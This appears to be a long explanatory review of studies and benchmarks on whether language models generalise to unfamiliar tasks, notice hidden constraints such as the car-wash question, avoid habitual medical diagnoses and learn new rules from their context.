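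The method a network favoured depended on its training data. Three common dice made up 90 per cent of the data, and a varying number of rare dice shared the rest. As the number of rare dice grew, networks moved from retrieving to counting. But when the researchers kept the amount of data per rare die constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. The networks seem to have learned to count because each rare die appeared too few times for them to memorise it.

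This is encouraging for general-purpose systems, whose training data contain a huge number of rare tasks. However, counting works for any die, so the new dice did not call for a different approach. The method also depended on the past being easy to summarise. In a further experiment with nested brackets, where a symbol may depend on another far back, the network's internal states lacked this tidy structure. Natural language also has many long-range dependencies, and Yan and colleagues leave open which natural data would fit their account.

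They also examined 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as translating a word into French or giving its opposite. The unfamiliar versions altered the word or the answer unnaturally, like the backward French above. As a model saw more examples of a familiar task, its internal state moved towards the direction for that task. With the altered versions, the state stayed nearly at right angles to all the familiar directions. This suggests that the models did not simply mistake the altered task for a known one, as the two-task Bayesian did. It does not show that they solved it, and the researchers did not intervene inside these larger models to find out what the states did.

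### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Current models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If they can reason their way through an unfamiliar problem, it matters less whether they have seen that type of problem before.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row gives four combinations. Models trained on three of these and tested on the fourth produced a fully correct solution 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the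 combinations they had trained on. Models tested on an operation they had never seen scored zero.

Some models had learned only to change the letters and then move the first one. When the researchers asked them to do these steps in the opposite order, all their final answers were right, but all their written reasoning was wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could follow the familiar routine and still produce the right string. Anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models had mastered the new task.

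Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Inserting stray symbols into the question reduced accuracy more than swapping or deleting parts of it. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after further training on the letter tasks.

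These results are solid, but they show less about reasoning in general than the title suggests. A model trained on only three combinations of two operations can learn three separate routines, so it has almost no need to learn how to combine operations. The dice and weighted-sum results suggest that such narrow training leads to memorising. The larger models had been trained on much broader data, but their extra training on the letter tasks was just as narrow. The failures were also easy to repair, since adding new cases amounting to 0.015 per cent of the data was generally enough for a model to learn the unseen combination quickly. Critics who hold that every repair is local would want to know whether a model repaired in this way also does better on the next new operation, and this experiment does not settle that.

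Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, found the opposite under different training. Each prompt listed the links of two separate 12-point chains, in no useful order, and named a starting point. The model had to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. Training rewarded only the right final answer and gave no guidance on the steps. The researchers trained a very small transformer on starting points at most four steps from the end, then tested it on starting points up to 11 steps away. The transformer solved every test case by following the chain one link at a time.

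They also proved a version of this for a simplified transformer. If enough of the training problems are easy, the model learns the step-by-step method, which then works from any starting point. If all are hard, the model stays essentially unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because it almost never gets a reward that can be traced back to a good step.

The same thing happened in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had to find the value of a variable by working through a set of equations. Every answer was 0 or 1, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model's scores on the hardest problems, at level 15, were as follows.

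| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model trained only on problems up to level 10 therefore did far better at level 15 than one trained only on level 15. Variety alone does not explain the benefit, since training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8 per cent, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9 per cent. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

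The two studies differ in many ways, and it is hard to say which difference matters. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate worked solutions, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues rewarded results. A longer chain only requires more of the same step, whereas a new operation requires a step that the model has never taken. The tiny transformer also had no information about the order in which the links were listed, so it could not learn a shortcut based on their position. Together the studies refute the claims that a fluent chain of reasoning shows a general method and that learned reasoning never extends beyond its training range. In every test, however, the prompt made clear what to do, so the studies show how well a model carries out a rule but not whether it would choose the right rule for itself.

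### Having the information and using it

A model can also pick up the relevant facts from a prompt and then fail to act on them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated everyday words to the squares of a grid. They then showed a model a long random walk over the grid, written as a sequence of words. If "city" often appears next to "wing" in the sequence, the two are probably neighbours on the grid. Next, they gave the model a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. The words' usual meanings didn't help, so the model had to use the layout it had just seen.

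The researchers examined the internal representations of four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. As the walk went on, the representations of neighbouring words moved closer together until they mirrored the grid, so the models had in some sense learned the layout. Yet the best of them got only about 40 per cent of the answers right on a four-by-four grid, which is hardly better than clever guessing. When the rule is one square down, naming any neighbour of the word is right a third of the time. When the rule is two squares down, the examples use up 12 of the 16 words, so excluding the word being asked about leaves three to choose from, and a guess is again right a third of the time.

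Accuracy rose sharply, in some cases to more than 75 per cent, when the prompt stated the position of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models could also continue the walk with a valid next word immediately, but they did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply. Dennett's first robot similarly failed to use what it knew. It knew the bomb was on the wagon but did not realise that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

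Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all of which reason in writing before they answer. These models did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100 per cent when the prompt stated the layout. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid helped, but they still made some errors. So for these models much of the difficulty lay in working out the layout in a form they could use.

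All four models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The paper also gives no scores for people, and few people could reconstruct a grid from a 1,500-word random walk without taking notes. The more lasting finding is that a model can contain information that has little effect on its answer. A model that misjudges a context may therefore still have encoded the decisive detail.

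### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on puzzles and thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The thresholds do not carry over to the larger models. Nobody can say how many degrees "clear the table" lies from the centre of a language model's training tasks, because that would require a list of those tasks and a measure of how similar any two tasks are. Goddard and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to measure similarity outside simple cases like theirs.

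The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to frontier models. In both the weighted-sum and dice experiments, more varied training tasks pushed models from memorising towards methods that work on new tasks. Frontier models have far more varied training than any model in these experiments, so experiments with three or four training tasks probably overstate how brittle frontier models are. Frontier models can also check their work in writing and run code, which a small transformer predicting dice can't. But the puzzles had a clear boundary between known and new tasks, and a single general method, such as counting, that worked for both. Judging whether the things on a table are rubbish may have no such general method.

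Yan and colleagues' finding that retrieving and learning coexist in one network may matter most for judging context. Nobody has yet shown, by intervening inside a frontier model, that these models work in a similar way. If they do, a model could be able to work out an unusual task and still retrieve a common one whenever the prompt looks common enough. The backward French words are so odd that the task is almost obviously new, whereas nothing in a request to clear the clubhouse table suggests an unusual task.

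## Do models notice the detail that changes the right answer?

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Somebody wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This is a hidden constraint, a condition that the right answer must meet but the question doesn't state. The question does mention the short distance, which suggests walking.

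As with the clubhouse table, everything here is familiar. This case is difficult because a common rule, to walk if the place is near, seems to fit.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the question for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI systems. On the first try, 42 of the 53 models recommended walking. When each model answered ten more times, only five recommended driving all ten times, and 33 never did. The reasons given in the wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

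Some of the right answers came with reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones. The first answer from Perplexity's model Sonar was to drive, but the reason given was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. All ten answers in later runs repeated this argument but concluded that one should walk.

Answering "drive" is weak evidence that a model has noticed the car needs to be at the car wash. The model may have learned that driving is the safer recommendation, or its training data may have included this very question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by changing the errand. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so a model that has taken account of the constraint will change its answer to "walk". A model that simply favours driving will still say "drive".

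### Does the constraint decide the answer?

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models. The developers of such models publish the weights, so researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. For each question they calculated a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. At a score of 2, walking is about seven times as probable as driving.

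They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to buy coffee, where the sensible answer does depend on distance. If the constraint determined a model's answer, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. No model's score followed this pattern. The results for three of the models show what happened instead.

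| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B preferred walking to a car wash 10 metres away by odds of more than 100 to 1. This preference was weaker than it was for a coffee trip, and the model switched to driving at a shorter distance, so the purpose of the trip had some influence, but only as one more consideration to weigh against distance. In all seven models, the car-wash scores were lower than the coffee scores but fell with distance in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97.

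Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in every version of the original question. Its preference for walking was slight even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so it took little to reverse it. It did not repeat this success in Wunderlich's experiment, where it said to drive in one run out of ten.

The models in the distance experiment had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, which is not how people usually use them. A score that changes with distance is also not a mistake in itself, since the user sees only which answer scores highest. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment about carrying a heavy purchase home. The scores again changed with distance, but the constraint lowered them so much that four out of six models chose correctly at every distance. A constraint that only shifts the score can therefore still be enough if the shift is large, though for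 the car wash it was usually too small.

### Which constraints do models miss?

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran it on 14 models to find out how widespread the problem is. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with one of five kinds of hidden constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
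|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

The models got 84.2 per cent of these prompts right overall, so the car-wash question is an unusually hard example of its type. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6 per cent of the presence prompts right and Llama 4 Scout 29.4 per cent. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70 per cent with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, to 84 per cent with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

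The last row of the table casts doubt on a question from the distance experiments. Li and colleagues had also asked about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, and they counted driving as correct, but a model could reasonably advise against driving on a flat tyre.

HOB also has 141 prompts rewritten so that the constraint no longer applies. Models averaged 73.9 per cent accuracy on these, and 11 of the 14 did worse than on the prompts with a constraint. This suggests that some models had been getting the right answer out of general caution. However, the rewriting changed a good deal besides the constraint. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were close enough for a clean comparison.

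### Counting both kinds of mistake

CORE-100, the third test in the paper, fixes this with 100 minimal pairs. Each pair is two versions of a question that differ only by a small edit that changes the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The versions in a pair never differ in length by more than two words.

Two probabilities describe how a model responds to such pairs. The first, p_A, is the probability that it chooses the action that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint is present (the active version). The second, p_R, is the probability that it chooses that same action once the edit has removed the constraint. Li and colleagues combine them as follows:

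S = p_A − p_R

SBA = (1 + S) ÷ 2

p_A − SBA = (OA − UA) ÷ 2

Selectivity (S) is how much more often a model acts on a constraint when it applies than when it does not. Selective balanced accuracy (SBA) is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Over-activation (OA) is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and equals p_R. Under-activation (UA) is how often it misses a constraint that is present, and equals 1 − p_A.

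A model that always recommended driving would have p_A and p_R both equal to 1, so its selectivity would be 0 and its SBA 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. It would still get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the original car-wash one.

GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action in 91.6 per cent of its answers when the constraint was present and in 30.6 per cent when it was absent. Its selectivity is therefore 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, and its SBA is (1 + 0.610) ÷ 2 = 0.805. A test of active questions alone would give it a score of 0.916, which is 0.111 too high. The third formula also gives 0.111, as half the difference between over-activation (0.306) and under-activation (1 − 0.916 = 0.084). The conventional score is too high because GPT-5.4 over-activated more often than it under-activated, and the conventional test detects only under-activation.

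Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 on ten models in July 2026, with seven answers per question. The conventional score overstated the performance of all ten, by 0.043 to 0.111. Six of the models appear below, in order of SBA.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | SBA | Rank by p_A | Rank by SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
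| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which put it first by the conventional measure. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually kept respecting the constraint after the edit had removed it, and counting these errors moved it down to fourth. Llama 4 Scout made the same mistake in 39 scenarios and overlooked a real constraint in 19. The models were not answering at random, because only one model, in one scenario, got both versions wrong by ignoring the constraint when it was present and respecting it after it was removed.

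Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The comparison favours the humans, because their ratings also decided which questions to include, and Li and colleagues call the human figure of 0.867 optimistic for this reason. Five people rated each version of a question, and the study included a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version. This rule guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the four best models all include the human figure. On these everyday questions, the best models of mid-2026 were about as good as attentive people at telling whether a constraint applied, and the weaker ones were clearly worse.

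Models again overlooked presence constraints most often. Averaged over all ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly, though there were only 16 such scenarios, while GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent of its answers right. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem therefore holds for GPT-5.4 but not for the other two. The remaining errors of those two models were almost all over-activation, which was about equally common for all five kinds of constraint.

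CORE-100 also hints at where the reasoning goes wrong. A third version of each question added a clause stating the constraint, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. A fourth instead added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80 to 97 per cent, and the irrelevant clause made no difference. The model could evidently choose the right action when the question stated the constraint. When it overlooked a constraint, this was mostly because it had not recalled the relevant fact.

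There is little evidence on newer models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll with one vote per model, GPT-5.5's answer was to walk and Claude Opus 4.8's was to drive. In Opper's larger poll of 50 models, also undated, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. A single vote is weak evidence about a model, because the model may answer differently the next time. The question is also so well known that a model can learn the answer from its training data. Even a perfect record would therefore mean little unless the model was also tested on the gift-card version.

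### Can better prompts fix it?

If a model has simply not considered the decisive fact, a prompt that makes it stop and think might be enough. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, mentioned earlier, seems to support this. The study put the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six prompts, 20 times each. With no special prompt, the model never gave the right answer, which is to drive. It was right 30 per cent of the time when the prompt gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home. When the prompt instead made it set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 85 per cent of the time. Combining all the prompts raised this to 100 per cent.

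How the model described the task may explain why this worked. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials of the four-part prompt, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This difference may also explain why presence constraints are so hard. A question about walking or driving is about how a person should travel, and the object that has to come along appears only in the reason for the trip.

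The model had the necessary knowledge. After it answered wrongly with no special prompt, the researcher asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. That question almost gives the answer away, so the result shows only that the model could use the fact once somebody had pointed to it.

A repair like this can fail inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short prompt, and the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the four-part instruction inside the real prompt of an interview-coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines, the success rate fell to 0 per cent with one user profile and 30 per cent with another. Jo thinks the long prompt's instruction to lead with specifics made the model commit to an answer before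 reasoning. In one run, the model recommended walking in its first line and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

The two studies used only one question, and neither included a version in which walking was the right answer. A prompt that made the model recommend driving to everybody, including people on their way to buy a gift card, would also have scored 100 per cent. The follow-up did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question without the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the prompt and how much from the newer model.

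Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models using CORE-100. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount. Breaking down the goal raised selectivity by 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, which was already one of the most selective models. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, since it raised over-activation by about five points and left accuracy on active questions almost unchanged.

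A fourth prompt did much more harm. It told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's over-activation rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on active questions barely changed, so a conventional test would not have revealed any problem.

Prompting may still be useful despite these results. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt and did not test whether more time to reason would help. Their four models did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained so much from the four-part prompt. GPT-5.4's results also differed between their two benchmarks. On HOB, the prompt that asked for a list of conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten runs from 72 to 82 per cent where a constraint applied, and from 59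 to 71 per cent where it did not, which looks like a real improvement in both cases. Li and colleagues cannot say which of the many differences between HOB and CORE-100 explains the different results, but CORE-100's pairs are much better controlled.

HOB contains one clear case of a misleading overall score. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51 to 58 per cent, but on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, the score fell from 67 to 57 per cent.

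Knowing about the constraint can also mislead a grader. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers they already knew to be right or wrong. When its instructions described the constraint that applied in the active version, as a marking guide shared by both versions might, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 answers in the test correctly.

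### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question also includes about six numbers, such as prices and distances, that could lead the model to start calculating. To pass, the model had to point out the problem and not produce a plan that assumed it away. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 8.8 per cent.

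These figures are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues do not present them as such evidence. To build SaliTrap, they gave draft questions to a rotating pool of GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek R1, and kept questions that those models failed. If a model spotted the problem in a question too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. All four were also among the 12 models tested, so the selection put them at a particular disadvantage, which makes the ranking hard to interpret.

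SaliTrap shows that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills. GLM-5.1 recognised early on that the request was impossible but went ahead with the calculation anyway in 44 per cent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the relevant fact without the task. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were right. They infer that the models have the common sense but that the way the task is framed suppresses it. However, the experiment included only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it would be expected to know the fact. It left out the answers in which the model never noticed the problem, which could show missing knowledge.

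Wu and colleagues also found that short instructions, such as one to check first whether the task is feasible, substantially raised the scores of the two models they tried. But their benchmark includes no feasible requests, so a model that doubted every request would score very well on it, even though it would annoy users whose requests were feasible.

### Old habits in medical diagnosis

People are known to over-apply familiar solutions. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people had to measure an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and had to measure 20. The long method still works here, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people kept using the long method. In a later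 problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only the simple method works, and many people failed to find it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental attitude or set.

In medicine, the familiar solution is the diagnosis that usually goes with a set of symptoms. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* points out that language models score very well on medical exam questions but have done less well in simulated consultations and in recommendations for real emergency-room patients. Exam questions mostly describe typical cases, so they rarely test whether a model can reject the usual answer when it is wrong.

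Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built a test of exactly this from 5,383 pairs of invented patients, covering 49 diseases. The first patient in each pair, the control case, has one disease. The second, the trap case, has the same story except that the evidence that tells two similar diseases apart now points to the other one. Their main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs with the control case right and the control's diagnosis repeated for the trap case ÷ pairs with the control case right

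Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and agent systems on pairs of patient cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest bias trap rate of any general-purpose model, at 60.9 per cent. Out of every 1,000 pairs, it diagnosed the first patient, the control case, correctly in about 536. In 326 of those 536 pairs it gave the second patient the same diagnosis, which is the error the bias trap rate measures. It diagnosed both patients correctly in 110 and gave the second patient a different wrong diagnosis in 100. GPT-5's bias trap rate was 51.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 43.0 per cent.

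Chen and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their conclusion that stronger models are more vulnerable because they have learned the usual patterns better and depart from them less easily. A model can have a low bias trap rate because it gets the trap case wrong in some other way. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had one of the lowest rates, at 36.7 per cent, but when it got the control case right, it got the trap case right only 21 per cent of the time. For GPT-5 that second figure was 29 per cent, about the same as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly by this measure, at 20 per cent, but strong models in general did not.

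The control cases are also hard. Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest rival differed by at most half a percentage point in the source data. The best general-purpose model got only 54 per cent of the control cases right. Some of the right answers must have been close calls, and a model that repeats a diagnosis after a close call is not necessarily doing so out of habit.

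GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to verify the questions before being tested on them. A pair was included only if at least two of the three models agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. If anything, this should have favoured them, because it filtered out cases they could not follow. Yet when they diagnosed the control case correctly, they repeated that diagnosis for the trap case between 46 and 61 per cent of the time. Perhaps the models can recognise the decisive evidence when somebody proposes the diagnosis it supports, but do not look for it unprompted. They may instead have agreed too readily with the proposed diagnoses when they checked the pairs, but this cannot explain most of the failures, because four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96 per cent of them valid.

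Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes Qwen3-32B search for evidence for and against each possible disease. It cut the model's bias trap rate from 43.5 to 33.8 per cent and doubled the share of pairs with both patients diagnosed correctly, from 12 to 24 per cent. Much of the gain in correct pairs came from the control cases, where accuracy rose from 40 to 69 per cent. Among pairs with a correct control diagnosis, accuracy on the trap case rose only from 29 to 35 per cent. The system had also learned from thousands of pairs made in the same way from the same 49 diseases, so MedEinst does not test whether it would help with other diseases.

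The study came out in January 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones in it, so its percentages can't be used to predict what a patient would get from a current system.

### Don't people make these mistakes too?

People sometimes miss the detail too, as Luchins showed and the car-wash question confirmed. Wunderlich's article reports a poll in which 10,000 people answered the question by choosing between two buttons, and 71.5 per cent correctly chose to drive. GPT-5 was about as reliable, with seven correct answers in ten runs, and seven of the 53 models did better.

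So a model's failure on such a question does not by itself show that it lacks something all people have. But the available comparisons with people are all flawed. The poll probably understates what people can do, since many may have tapped a button without much thought. The raters for CORE-100 were trained and paid, and their score is too high because the questions were chosen using their own ratings. A fair comparison would require testing a new group of people on the finished questions. MedEinst has no human score, because its physicians checked the cases without having to diagnose them.

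The objection is weaker as a defence of relying on these systems. When 28.5 per cent of people get a question wrong, someone who asks a few friends will probably hear the right answer from at least one of them. But 33 of the models Wunderlich tested gave the wrong answer in all ten runs, so asking one of them again would not have helped. People are also more likely to catch the error before it matters. Many of those who pressed the wrong button would presumably still have taken their keys when they went out to wash the car, because they would have seen the car in front of them.

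## Do models know when to follow the rules they are given and when to set them aside?

The car-wash question leaves out the decisive condition, so the model has to think of it. In ordinary use, someone often supplies the rules, in a manual, a company policy, an earlier message or a few worked examples. The model can then ignore a rule that applies or follow one that doesn't. A waiter makes the first mistake by reading the clubhouse's rule about leaving members' belongings alone and clearing the tables anyway. A waiter who goes back to the restaurant and leaves dirty plates on the tables because of that rule makes the second.

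A model that always follows the prompt never neglects a supplied rule, but it also follows false ones. Relying only on knowledge from training prevents that mistake but leads a model to neglect valid rules. Most tests measure only one of the two mistakes, so their scores have the same weakness as those from a car-wash test without the gift-card version.

### Rules a model has never seen

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues released CL-bench, which tests whether models can learn new rules and facts from a prompt and then use them. It has 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Experts invented the material, altered real material (by changing a scientific definition, for example) or took it from obscure or very recent sources. Each prompt contains everything the task requires, so a model cannot fail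 because of a bad search.

GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7 per cent of the tasks. The models averaged 17.2 per cent overall, and 11.8 per cent on tasks where they had to discover a law from data or reason about a simulated environment.

These scores look worse than they are, because a model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement on a list, and the lists average 16.6 requirements. A model that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, with misses occurring at random, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

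In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to call a function that would skip the safety checks. The drone's manual listed no such function. Gemini 3 Pro rightly followed the manual over the user and refused to call it, but its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance, the drone's number and the destination, which the manual also required. Its response met two of the four requirements.

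*CL-bench Life* (2026), an April follow-up from the same Tencent and Fudan University project, has 405 tasks based on messier material, such as group chats, bank statements and workout logs. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3 per cent. It would have scored about 77 per cent if meeting 60 per cent of a task's requirements had been enough to pass. When the researchers removed the context and left only the final request, its score fell to 1.7 per cent, so it could hardly ever have answered from general knowledge.

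The two benchmarks also classify failed answers by type of error, and one answer can contain several types. On CL-bench Life, between 76 and 84 per cent of each model's failed answers misused the context, meaning that the model used the relevant information but misread it or combined it wrongly. Between 35 and 45 per cent left out relevant information. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified the woman who had set up a work chat channel as the senior person in it, although a colleague made the final decisions. On CL-bench, the two kinds of failure were about equally common.

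### Have the scores improved?

Scores have risen only slightly. *Learning to Learn from Context*, a September 2026 paper from the AllSpark Team, reports the highest recent scores for models that answer without added steps. Hy4-preview achieved them. It was made by Tencent, which also helped build both benchmarks. Two other studies reached higher scores by adding steps around the model. The table shows the best result of each kind.

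| Benchmark | Best at release | Best recent score, answering directly | Best recent score with added steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | 23.7% (GPT-5.1) | 27.6% (Hy4-preview) | 28.1% (GPT-5.1) |
| CL-bench Life | 19.3% (GPT-5.4) | 21.5% (Hy4-preview) | 28.4% (Grok 4.7) |

Neither the September paper nor the October study behind the Grok result tested a Claude or Gemini model, so the best systems may well do better than this.

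The October study also offers an explanation for why these tasks are hard. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who pastes in fifty chess games and mentions not being comfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models tested replied in chess notation. The rule against notation still applied, but the final request did not repeat it.

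This is typical. For 82 per cent of the requirements in CL-bench Life, the final request contains less than 60 per cent of the requirement's main words. The four models met 67 per cent of these requirements and 81 per cent of the others. Shared words are a crude measure of whether a request states a requirement, but the gap is large. The requirements are also fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5 per cent of the specification items it examined in CL-bench can be traced to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements.

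Qi and colleagues therefore had each model write two lists before answering. The first listed what the reply had to deliver, including rules from earlier messages, and the second listed the facts the model needed to find. The model then answered with both lists in view and checked its draft against them. The average score rose from 14.6 to 21.0 per cent, and Grok 4.7's score rose from 17.5 to 28.4 per cent.

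The paper's title overstates how much the questions helped. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to GPT-6-Luna, a fixed set of general instructions, such as to look for later corrections and include every item that qualifies, raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 percentage points. The lists written for each task added 1.6 points. Checking the draft afterwards added 0.7, which could be chance.

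### Training models to rely on a document

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tried to fix the weakness by training. The researchers had a language model change the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents, so that anything a model remembered about the originals would be wrong. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document, but scored almost zero after the rewrite.

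A language model then wrote questions about each altered document, with a list of requirements for the answer. Another model, the teacher, answered every question once with the document and once without it. The researchers kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60 per cent of the requirements with the document and at most 30 per cent without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points. That left 9,625 examples. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned from the teacher's reasoning and answers, and then from rewards for meeting the requirements. Its CL-bench score rose from 13.7 to 24.6 per cent.

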